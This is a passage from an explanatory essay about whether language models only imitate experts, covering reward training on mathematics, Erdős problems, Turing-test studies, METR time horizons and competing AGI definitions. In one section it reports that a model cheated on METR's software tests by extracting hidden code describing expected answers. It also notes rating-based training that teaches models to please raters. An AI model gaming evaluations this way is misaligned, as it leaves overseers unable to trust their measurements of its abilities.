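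For a language model, an automatic check of a mathematical answer can take the place of winning. In a simple version of the method, a correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Training then changes the probability of each attempt in proportion to:

reward − average reward

If 10 attempts out of 1,000 succeed, the average reward is 0.01. Each success gets a weight of 0.99, which makes its steps more probable, and each failure gets a weight of −0.01. In the next round the model might succeed 20 times, and so on.

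A model trained by imitation has no avoidable prediction error left once it exactly matches the probabilities of human writing, even on problems that people usually get wrong. Training by reward could still improve the same model by getting it to solve more of those problems. Imitation is still a very useful start, because a model that had never read any mathematics would almost never find a proof by chance, and if none of the 1,000 attempts succeeds, every attempt gets a weight of zero and the model learns nothing. Training by reward also gives sparser feedback, since a long attempt may get a single score at the end, while imitation gives feedback on every token.

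### Sixty-eight open problems

Unsolved mathematical problems are a good place to look for evidence that a system can surpass its sources, because there is no solution to copy. AI companies have announced several results on such problems, but they seldom disclose how many problems they tried or how much they spent. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports a more controlled test. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who keeps a catalogue of problems posed by Paul Erdős, chose 68 of the 652 that were unsolved at the time. He considered all 68 both significant and difficult, and a human solution to any of them would have merited a paper in a high-level journal.

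Each model got one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with no human help and a limit of $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and varying software. Over all attempts, it solved 5 of the 68 problems, at a total cost of more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original test. It solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four, but two others in only one of three attempts. On most of the remaining problems, it failed between two and five times.

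One of the five problems dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different total. The powers of two 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Mathematicians had found sets that brought the fraction down to about 0.22. Astra proved that it can be as small as one likes if n is large enough, so the conjecture is false. Astra also solved the problem during the original test, but that solution cost $405, so it did not count towards the score.

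In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) checked the proofs with a separate program made by the organisation that develops Lean. It confirmed that each submission proved exactly the stated conjecture and used no extra assumptions, then reran the whole proof in an isolated environment. Most of the formal statements came from an existing public library, and Bloom reviewed the 18 that AI had translated into Lean. A statement or the checking software could still contain an error, but these checks provide much stronger evidence than a company's word or a referee's quick reading.

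The checker can't detect whether a proof contains a new idea. Adamczewski and Bloom note that solutions to open problems often recombine known techniques, and that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change that everyone had missed. Mathematicians had not yet fully understood Astra's proofs, so some of its success could be large-scale interpolation, which Cunningham's imitator can also do. The test also didn't compare versions of Astra with and without training by reward, so it can't show how much that training contributed.

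The scores may also understate what the models can do, because a model could find a good argument but reach its spending limit before it finishes formalising it. An OpenAI model's 18-page solution to another Erdős problem, on how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane, became 1.2 million lines when written in Lean.

Progress since the test has been fast. By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, with or without AI. Many of the solutions were among the more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. The total of 17 isn't comparable with Astra's score of 2, because the later solvers had no fixed budget.

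The most famous result came in September, when OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof, with a Lean version, that the standard equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. Mathematicians had worked on the question for about 90 years. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery*, the effort used about 10,000 copies of the system in parallel and cost millions of dollars. Two mathematicians had been nearing a solution with help from AI, and one of them questioned whether OpenAI had drawn on their approach. OpenAI denied accessing their data. The proof may well be correct, but because of the dispute it is weaker evidence of what a system can find alone than Epoch's test is.

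### What is still simulated

The word "simulated" implies an original. A model that writes a standard note about Addison's disease could be copying the notes of thousands of endocrinologists. But Astra had no disproof of Erdős's 1931 conjecture to copy, because no mathematician had produced one in 95 years. In that case, "simulated" describes at most how the work was done, and we can infer very little from it about how good the work is.

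A system may imitate even the experts' manner poorly. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believed the 166-page Navier–Stokes proof was technically correct but had learned very little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said it was "not written for humans". A judge of the kind that k-performance assumes might identify the machine within a page, though no human expert had solved the problem. The mathematician Terence Tao complained that AI companies produce answers without the insight into why an approach worked, and rarely disclose the approaches that failed. Readers then see the product without the process, as a model does when it trains on experts' writing.

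These results are only weak evidence against Ruthenis's 2023 prediction, which did not cover systems trained heavily by reward. But "only imitates experts" no longer describes current systems, so someone advising a hospital can't use it to argue that such a system must be worse than the experts.

### Where nobody can check the answer

The case for surpassing experts is much weaker in fields where no program can grade the answer. *Process vs. Product* asked how one would score a million novels written by an AI. In medicine, the result that matters is often the patient's health a year later, which depends partly on luck. A trial needs about 900 patients on each treatment to reliably distinguish one that helps 85 percent of patients from one that helps 80 percent. Developers also can't ethically try thousands of bad treatments to find a good one, the way they can have a computer check thousands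 of proofs overnight.

Training on human ratings instead uses the tacit knowledge in Cunningham's model, so it may produce better work than the raters could. But it can also teach a model to please the raters. The crowd workers who rated imitations of ChatGPT were impressed by the imitations' style, even though their accuracy stayed flat or fell. Expert raters would be harder to fool, but a model rewarded by endocrinologists will still tend to learn whatever mistakes endocrinologists share.

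Habits learned on problems with checkable answers, such as testing a conclusion against each finding, could plausibly carry over to medicine. A high score in mathematics doesn't show that they do, so developers would have to test this on patients' cases. Even if the habits don't carry over, a model could beat the typical doctor by making fewer careless mistakes and drawing on more specialties. It is much less likely to correct an error that nearly every doctor makes and few records reveal.

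Even mathematics is only partly checkable, because Lean can confirm that a proof is correct but not that the question was worth asking. Erdős was as celebrated for his questions as for his theorems, and Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their test measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them.

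## Do today's models pass as experts, and for how long?

The indistinguishability objection matters in practice only if language models can pass as experts. In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a *Nature* commentary that the best models already have general intelligence. They informally defined a general intelligence as "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they thought any exact threshold would be arbitrary.

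Johnson sets out their standard in an article for the University of California. A generally intelligent system needs both breadth, meaning ability in fields as different as mathematics and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance in those fields. The evidence comes in three tiers: adequate conversation, as Turing's test requires; expert performance, which includes winning gold medals at academic olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields; and superhuman performance, which requires revolutionary discoveries. Chen and colleagues held that the best models had reached the expert tier, and that requiring the superhuman tier would be unfair because hardly any people reach it.

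They made the same argument about mistakes. Everyone makes them, even in their own specialty, and people sincerely report false memories, yet we still call them intelligent. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks one absurd answer disqualifies a model. But most people with general intelligence couldn't pass as an endocrinologist for five minutes, so a model could meet this standard for general intelligence and still be a poor simulated expert.

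One reader quoted in Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) thought a fair comparison should also account for a model's advantages. No physicist has a model's memory or has read as much, and a person with those advantages might do at least as well as the model.

### Oracles, Hawking and unwritten reasons

Chen and colleagues answered most objections by describing someone who has the supposed defect and is still intelligent. To the objection that models don't set their own goals, they replied with the example of an oracle that speaks only when asked. For the lack of a body, they cited Stephen Hawking, who worked almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. To the objection that models need far more examples than a child, they replied that a chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took a year.

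Several philosophers replied on Daily Nous. Daniel Story pointed out that some human cognitive tasks involve movement, so it is odd to define general intelligence by human tasks and then dismiss the demand for a body as a bias towards humans. Will Conner suggested that the demand is really for a system that gets feedback from its surroundings and adapts to it. Hawking did that all his life, as does a doctor who changes a dose after a blood test. The chess example isn't an answer to Chollet either, because he defines intelligence by how efficiently someone learns.

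Elisa Freschi objected that models make different kinds of mistakes from people. Another commenter added that a professor can usually say which parts of her answer she is unsure of, while a model's errors are unpredictable. That matters a lot in medicine, because a doctor who knows she is unsure can order another test.

*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, describes a 2025 study that gives some evidence for this difference. People and models rated the reliability of news sources under the same conditions, and their final ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people often lowered their confidence or declined to judge, while the models tended to give confident ratings. The models tested are now old, but testers can easily repeat the comparison by recording a system's confidence as well as its accuracy.

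Tim Maudlin raised Block's lookup table again and added an argument about evidence. A shopper can usually tell at a glance that a piece of fruit was grown. If she learned that many people had spent years making convincing artificial fruit, a glance would no longer be enough. This is a good reason to want harder tests for machines than for people. Maudlin went further and said, when asked, that no results, however good, could persuade him by themselves.

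Other critics objected to how Chen and colleagues set up the question. In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, Feser (2026) wanted them to settle what intelligence is before asking how to detect it, and thought their arguments often assumed their conclusions. *Turing cycles*, a blog post from the same month, criticized them for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as though the terms were interchangeable.

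A comment on Leiter Reports reported that law professors have found that models decide cases more like law students than like real judges. Models learn from judges' written opinions, which leave out some of the judges' reasons. The finding is second-hand, but it is what one would expect if training text leaves out much of the process behind expert work. If so, a simulated judge could write a flawless opinion and still decide the case wrongly.

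### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI's Greg Brockman ended the company's press briefing on GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". He personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Siegler notes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". A few days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called it "a very poorly defined term".

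A claim this vague is hard to test. Brockman had been more specific earlier in the year, when he told an interviewer that he was "70 to 80% there". R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quotes his prediction that within a couple of years AI would still be "jagged", with uneven abilities, but able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. According to OpenAI's own figures, reported by Live Science, Astra scored 98 percent on a set of very hard mathematical problems but 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, which tests multi-step business tasks across different applications. So Astra's abilities were still uneven, and the weakest were still well below what doing "almost any" task would require.

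Customers' impressions were more favourable. An executive at Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, said Astra approached legal work like "a discerning lawyer", separating established records from other documents and pointing out unsupported assumptions. OpenAI published this in its launch announcement, so it is weak evidence. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, ranked Astra lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on workplace tasks from 44 occupations.

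Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, replied to Brockman on launch day. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) accepted that Astra seemed to be a genuine advance and was pleased that it built symbolic models of unfamiliar games, an approach he had recommended for years. But he denied that its success on ARC-AGI-3 proved AGI. He thought the key question was how robust the ability was, and he expected Astra to do best where answers can be checked and to have many problems with open-ended work. He called this view very tentative. He also mentioned a bet from the end of 2024 on ten tasks. As far as he knew, no AI had completed any of them. Fixing the list in advance is useful because neither side can change the standard after seeing the results.

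ACS's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* quotes the AI researcher Toby Walsh, who doubts that there will ever be a single test for AGI. Researchers can still measure how long a model passes as an expert and which judges it convinces.

### Five minutes with a stranger

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran a version of Turing's game close to the original. Each judge exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at once for five minutes, then had to say which was the person. Judges guessing at random would mistake the machine for the person half the time.

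Judges comparing GPT-4.5 with a real person chose the model as the human 73 percent of the time when it was prompted to play a shy young person who knew internet slang. They chose Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, 56 percent of the time with the same prompt. Without the persona, GPT-4.5's rate fell to 36 percent. Dolan (2026) reports in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* that the peer-reviewed journal *PNAS* published the research in May 2026.

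The persona probably led GPT-4.5 to hide some of what it knew. Results for two other systems show more clearly that the game barely measures competence. ELIZA, Weizenbaum's keyword program from the 1960s, passed as human 23 percent of the time, and GPT-4o without a persona passed 21 percent of the time, although only GPT-4o could write working software or explain a contract. The judges mostly made small talk and asked about daily life, so the machines had little chance to show expertise or the lack of it.

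Passing in text also does not guarantee passing in speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners judged English recordings of real people to be human 86.7 percent of the time, compared with 37.8 percent for the best speech system.

Studies so far have not shown that longer conversations make machines easier to detect, even though each message gives the judge more evidence. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) asked people to tell real online group discussions from model-written ones, and found no significant effect of length. In a further analysis, readers of 16-post threads did little better than chance, possibly because they had lost focus. *Human or Machine?* also found that length alone made no significant difference. The formula behind k-performance assumes that a human judge keeps gathering evidence, only more slowly than an ideal judge, but the readers of the long threads may have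 stopped gathering it.

### When the judge is the problem

A judge may fail to spot a machine because its text is just like a person's, or because the text differs and the judge doesn't notice. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) distinguished between these explanations using more than 3,800 human judges. Each read a short story involving something like a lie or misunderstanding, then two answers about it, one from a person and one from a model. Some had to pick the person's answer and others the model's. GPT-4 and GPT-5 also acted as judges.

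The researchers measured accuracy with a score called d′, which is 0 for someone who is guessing. People trying to find the human's answer scored 1.10 when the other answer came from GPT-4, but only 0.27 when it came from GPT-5. GPT-5 scored 2.01 at the same task with its own generation's answers. (GPT-4 had scored −1.11 with answers from its generation, so it usually mistook the machine for the human.)

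A simple statistical model could still identify the source from features such as length, typing errors and punctuation. It was correct 98 percent of the time for GPT-4 and 92.5 percent for GPT-5. GPT-5 wrote somewhat more like a person, but it also succeeded with human judges partly because they missed the remaining differences, mostly dense punctuation, repetition and a shortage of typing errors. None of these features shows whether a model understood the story.

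### Tasks that take people hours

METR, a research organisation, avoids the problem of gullible judges by giving models software tasks and checking whether they succeed. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it. Training a simple classifier takes about 45 minutes, for example, and training a robust image model takes about four hours. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which it should succeed in half of its attempts. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, and the model may need much more or less time to complete them.

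In May 2026, METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about two working days, but it considers measurements in that range unreliable. Only five of METR's 228 tasks were designed to take that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to one half, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model can do and plenty that it can't. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's earlier estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

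Cheating made the next measurement even less certain. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same basic software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated horizon was either 11.3 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated cheating attempts, and METR trusted neither figure.

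Even a reliable 50 percent horizon would be a generous measure of expertise, since few clients would hire a lawyer who fails half the time. METR also reports 80 percent horizons, which are much shorter. When METR introduced the measure in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50 percent horizon of about an hour and an 80 percent horizon of about 15 minutes.

### An hour and a month

Small risks add up over a long project, as they do in a long Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Suppose a model completes half of all 16-hour tasks, and that every hour of work carries the same risk of a mistake that ruins the result. Then:

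chance of success = 0.5^(hours/16)

Now suppose that developers improve the model so that it catches and repairs some of the mistakes that would have ruined its work. The chances of success would be:

| Length of the task | No improvement | Catches half of them | Catches 90 percent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 96% | 98% | 99.6% |
| 40 hours (a week) | 18% | 42% | 84% |
| 160 hours (a month) | 0.1% | 3% | 50% |

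The unimproved model passes nearly every one-hour examination but almost never finishes a month's work. Error correction largely determines the outcome over a month but makes little visible difference in an hour, so a one-hour examination hardly distinguishes this model from the best of the three. An examiner would need roughly 250 one-hour tests of each to tell them apart reliably, while a dozen month-long projects would usually be enough.

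The assumption of constant risk is too simple. It implies that the 80 percent horizon should be about a third of the 50 percent one, but for Claude 3.7 Sonnet it was about a quarter. Models fail some short tasks that they can't do and complete some long ones that suit them, so their chances over a month are probably better than the table suggests. People also make mistakes over a month. A doctor who chooses the wrong dose can usually correct it when the patient comes back or a blood test looks wrong, provided she recognises the problem.

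Memory also matters more in longer work. In a consultation of a few minutes, everything the patient said is still in the model's prompt. Over a month, the system has to record the right details and retrieve them later. If the patient mentions her steroid tablets at the first visit and the system's notes leave them out, its advice at the fourth visit may be dangerous even if its medical reasoning is sound. A human doctor can forget too, but seeing the patient again may remind her.

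Long projects also change while people are working on them. Lee points out that METR's tasks were well defined, self-contained and easy to check, whereas real tasks are often connected to other tasks and other people. It may be unclear what needs doing, and colleagues may disagree about whether it has been done well. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave an extreme example of the effect of length. According to R&D World, he said AGI had already arrived, meaning an AI that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, but he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

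### Work that specialists have to judge

In November 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding.

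In one task, models had to design new tests of AI systems. METR's researchers, who design such tests professionally, considered none of the models' designs useful. In another task, models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. METR had begun using this kind of material by September, when it included a collection of rated conceptual arguments among five tasks for Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026).

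Of these examples, the test designs come closest to a simulated expert submitting work to real experts, and the models scored zero. Most ideas for new tests are probably bad, so interpreting that score requires knowing how many human designs the same researchers would have rejected. Still, the result fits Marcus's prediction that the newest models would do best where a program can check the answer.

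METR measured partial success in another experiment, based on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, 82 recorded improvements had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR compared the cost of further progress by people and by AI. METR concluded from interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates that each further 1% gain in speed took a person about 16 hours, worth about $2,500. People spent most of that time on ideas that didn't work.

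METR then let six models continue from an already highly optimised version, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 improved the speed by about 1 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5 percent, while the apparent gains of two older models were random noise. METR also calculated the budget at which people and a model would achieve equal improvements. It ranged from nothing to $3,300, depending on the model, and above it people were better value. The project's maintainer thought that about 70 percent of the models' ideas were usable in principle, but that many weren't very original.

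Models also have plenty of room to improve on broader tests of professional work. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports that the best model scored 12 percent on its November benchmark, which covers eleven fields including law, finance, biology and chip design. The researchers deliberately made the benchmark very hard, so the score is better evidence that models have not mastered these fields than that models do worse than a typical professional.

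Models can be very useful without passing as experts for a whole project. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study suggesting that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. If that is right, a team could work twice as fast by having models write and test the code while people choose the questions and decide which results to believe.

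## How forecasters define AGI, and whether a simulated expert would count

A commenter on the forum post "A model-based approach to AI existential risk" explained what several well-known AGI forecasts predict. Some define AGI as a system that can pass a hard Turing test and match people on a set of intellectual tasks. Others, such as Epoch's Direct Approach, depend on how well a model imitates expert writing. The commenter concluded that these are essentially forecasts of a "human-expert-writer-simulator AI". If we accept such a definition, a good enough simulated expert is AGI, and the indistinguishability objection needs no further argument.

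The participant also warned against reading too much into this. AGI means only that a system is general, which GPT-4 plausibly was in some weak sense. Even if a system could write like any human expert, showing that it might take over from humanity would require many more assumptions. For example, it might need to carry out plans over months and have some reason to seize control. The date of the first good expert simulator may therefore be a poor guide to the date of the first dangerous AI.

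### A test that a stranger could apply

People who disagree about when AGI will arrive need an operational definition of it, meaning an observable test that someone with no stake in the answer could apply. Without one, an optimist and a sceptic can look at the same system in 2030 and both claim to have been right.

The Korean blogger Jason Lee (2026) discusses a forecast that left AGI undefined in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"). The 2026 edition of the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ended with nine predictions for the next year, the last of which was "AGI 2027". The report grades its own predictions every year, and it judged two of the previous ten correct, five partly correct and three wrong. One of the failures was a prediction that AI agents would account for more than 5 percent of large retailers' online sales. Agents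 did start buying things, but on a smaller scale, and the failure was informative because the prediction included a number. Without a definition of AGI, "AGI 2027" will be less informative whatever happens.

Lee also gives a possible defence of leaving AGI undefined. People disagree about what AGI is, and the definition a forecaster picks largely determines the date they predict, so it may be more honest to leave the definition out. But each reader then supplies a different one.

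A test can also be easy to apply but useless. In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, Marcus cites a news report that Microsoft and OpenAI were considering defining AGI as $100 billion in profits. Profits are easy to measure, but Marcus points out that Apple's iPhone would have counted as AGI long ago under this definition.

### Two questions and one clause

Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, has two questions about AGI. A user named Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, posed the older one. In an early version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, a single system has to do four things that a typical college-educated person could do easily:

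- pass a Turing test of the type that would win the silver Loebner Prize;
- score at least 90 percent on Winograd schemas, short puzzles that use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to;
- do as well as the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
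- learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms, with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The limit on SAT exams in the training data was presumably meant to make the system work out the mathematics instead of remembering past papers. But current models are trained on much of the internet, which probably includes far more than ten of these exams. On a strict reading, even a system that can disprove a conjecture of Erdős could therefore fail the "weakly general" test.

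The second question is about the first "general" AI system. Its criteria, copied in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, on a prediction market, are:

- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask difficult questions designed to expose the machine;
- assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari, at one eighth of full size, from ordinary instructions, once someone has supplied suitable robotic hardware;
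- average at least 90 percent on a set of exams in many fields, with at least 75 percent in each;
- solve at least 90 percent of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

This question requires only that some humans could do each of these things, and they need not be the same humans. Probably no living person could average 90 percent on the exams, which cover 57 subjects including law, medicine and physics. So this part of the question comes close to requiring a set of simulated experts.

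At some point, the requirement became easier. A March 2026 copy of the page, in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, no longer includes the minimum of 75 percent in each subject. The exams are multiple choice with four options, so guessing scores about 25 percent. A system that scored 95 percent in 53 subjects and guessed in the other four would average just over 90 percent. Those four could be anatomy, clinical knowledge, college medicine and professional medicine, in which case the system would do no better than chance on questions about Addison's disease. Such a system is unlikely, but the example shows how a small edit can change what a forecast is about, and most people who quote the forecast won't notice.

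Both questions also require the system to be "unified", meaning integrated enough to explain its reasoning on an exam question, for example, or to report its progress while it plays the game or builds the car. This requirement is meant to exclude a system "cobbled together" from separate programs, each specialised for one of the tests.

A single model that plays an endocrinologist in one conversation and a tax lawyer in another seems to satisfy this clause, because it is one piece of software. A program that forwards medical questions to one model and tax questions to another seems to fail, even if every answer is the same. It is less clear whether a product passes if it looks like one assistant but divides work between several models behind the scenes. The clause also doesn't guarantee that a system can combine its knowledge of different fields. The employee with Addison's disease needed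 a lawyer who knew some medicine, and a system could explain its answers well in each field without connecting the two.

Critics object that passing these four tests would not show that a system was good at anything else. Defenders reply that the tests are so different that one system could hardly pass them all without being general. This is reasonable if the developers haven't prepared the system for the tests, but the criteria allow them to train one model on all four. One trader in Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against it because of the requirements for a unified system and for playing Montezuma's Revenge.

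For the "general" question, a system can be judged to have passed based on a demonstration, a "confident credible statement" by its developers that it could pass, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts. A developer's statement could therefore settle the question without its system building the car, although forecasters would presumably argue about whether the statement was credible.

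### Definitions by work

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It doesn't specify how autonomous the systems must be, or whether "most" means most jobs, most tasks or most wages. It also doesn't exclude physical work, so a system that took over every American job that people can do entirely from home would still fall short of "most". The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that those jobs made up 37 percent of American jobs and paid 46 percent of all wages.

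Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022) gave a more exact definition in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, which offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that changed their charitable fund's estimates about AI. They asked readers to imagine that for every job a human can do, some computer program could do it for $25 an hour or less. The program was "not necessarily the same one every time", so the definition did not require a unified system. They would also count AI that transformed the economy to a similar extent without replacing every worker. They gave AGI in this sense a 20 percent chance of arriving by 2043.

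Marcus objects to economic definitions because a company could replace every job with a separate, specialised system. That would be impressive, but in his view none of those systems would be general. An employer may not care about the difference, but it matters when a new occupation appears, because somebody has to build another system to do it.

### Definitions by ability

In "Levels of AGI" (2023), Meredith Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind rated systems separately on how many kinds of task they can do and how well they do them, rather than setting a single threshold for AGI. An "emerging" AGI is at least somewhat better than an unskilled person over a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A "competent" one matches the median skilled adult at most of them, an "expert" one the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" the 99th. A "superhuman" one outperforms everybody.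 Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT at the "emerging" level in 2023, so by their scheme AGI had arguably begun to arrive.

"A Definition of AGI" (Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) instead compares AI with a well-educated adult, using a theory that psychologists developed from human intelligence tests. It scores ten abilities, each worth 10 percent: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. AGI requires 100 percent. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent, but both scored zero for storing long-term memories.

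The equal weights are a convenience, and nobody has shown that hearing matters exactly as much to general intelligence as reasoning does. The scores for each ability are more useful than the total, since a system with no lasting memory can have a high total and still be unable to do most jobs.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts from a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events. According to Lee, AGI in these forecasts means a system that outperforms a professional in the top tenth at 90 percent of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a person would cost. In another summary, the definition is stricter, and the system must beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI that was as good as the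 average endocrinologist, lawyer and accountant would not come close to meeting either standard.

### Asking someone for a verdict

Some forecasts define AGI by one person's judgment rather than a list of tests. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, participants estimated the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm that AGI existed. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports that superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance by 2030, 20.5 percent by 2050 and 74.8 percent by 2100.

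Letting Bostrom decide has the advantage that he can look at the actual system, whereas a list written in 2022 can become outdated if machines pass it in some unexpected way. But forecasters then have to predict his judgment as well as the technology. Two forecasters may give different answers because they expect different rates of progress or because they disagree about how high his standards are, and the answers don't show which. Bostrom was born in 1973, so anyone giving a probability for 2100 is presumably guessing what he would have said.

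According to Lee, the institute's expert panel also forecast a kind of verdict, estimating the chance that most panelists would agree that AGI had arrived. Predicting what experts will say is different from predicting what will be true, but the two are easy to confuse. In 2025, the institute reworded a report that had presented the share of panelists expected to choose a scenario as the probability of that scenario.

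Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast a narrower milestone called the Automated Coder. It arrives when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The company has a great deal of money at stake, which is a good reason to trust its preference. But it is unlikely to face exactly that choice, so forecasters would have to infer which option it would prefer.

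Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a very good record, defined AGI using a hard Turing test. According to Hadshar, the system has to pass against someone in the top 5 percent of people, who can also consult experts on various topics. This definition almost describes a system that simulates all experts.

### One system and ten tests

Suppose a system can write as well as an expert in any field, and in much the same way, for about three hours. It can look at pictures and listen to recordings, as current assistants can, but it has no body and remembers nothing after the session ends. If it wrote an excellent note on Monday about the woman with darkened palms, it would know nothing about her on Tuesday unless her doctor showed it the note.

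| Test | Result | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct Approach: predict an expert's writing | Pass | This is what the system does, provided the required text takes no more than three hours to write. |
| Samotsvety: Turing test against an able person with expert advisers | Pass | It can match the advisers for as long as such a test would normally last. |
| "Weakly general" question | Unclear | It may or may not learn the video game within a session, and it has probably read too many SAT exams. |
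| "General" question | Fail | Skill in writing gives it no ability to build the car, even with borrowed robot arms. |
| OpenAI's Charter | Fail | Most paid work is physical, or takes longer than three hours, or both. |
| Future Fund: cheap programs for every job | Fail | It can't do physical jobs, and probably wouldn't transform the economy as much as replacing everyone would. |
| Levels of AGI, "competent" or above | Unclear | Its existing skills are good enough, but it can learn new ones only until the session ends. |
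| Ten-part ability score | Fail | It gets nothing for storing long-term memories, so its total can't exceed 90 percent. |
| Expert panel's definition | Fail | Being as good as an expert is not the same as beating the top tenth, and most professional projects last longer than a session. |
| Bostrom affirms AGI | Unclear | It depends on what Bostrom thinks general intelligence requires. |

Two of these results depend on disputable judgements. Users could give the system its old notes at the start of each session, which for many purposes would replace memory, but Hendrycks and colleagues would treat this as a workaround for a missing ability. The Charter's definition also might not require long sessions, because managers can divide a large project into three-hour tasks. But then the managers, or another program, have to remember how the pieces fit together. On Chollet's definition, the result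 would depend on how quickly the system learned within the three hours, which cannot be judged from its expert writing.

Which test is harder depends on which abilities developers add to the system. With a lasting memory but no robotic skill, it could get 100 percent on the ability score and still fail the "general" question. With skilled control of robot arms but no lasting memory, it would fall short of 100 percent and forget each patient overnight. It could still pass as "general" if it could return to the half-built Ferrari the next morning and work out from the instructions where it had stopped.

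80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by an organisation that gives career advice, says the "general" question is both too strict and too lax. The question requires robotics, which a system wouldn't need to do remote jobs or help with research, but it doesn't test whether a system can pursue long projects or have new scientific insights. The system with robot arms and no memory is an example of the second problem. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* records a similar worry, that a rigid model unable to develop truly new abilities might pass. Only a handful of people traded on it, and they put the chance that the question was too weak at 76 percent.

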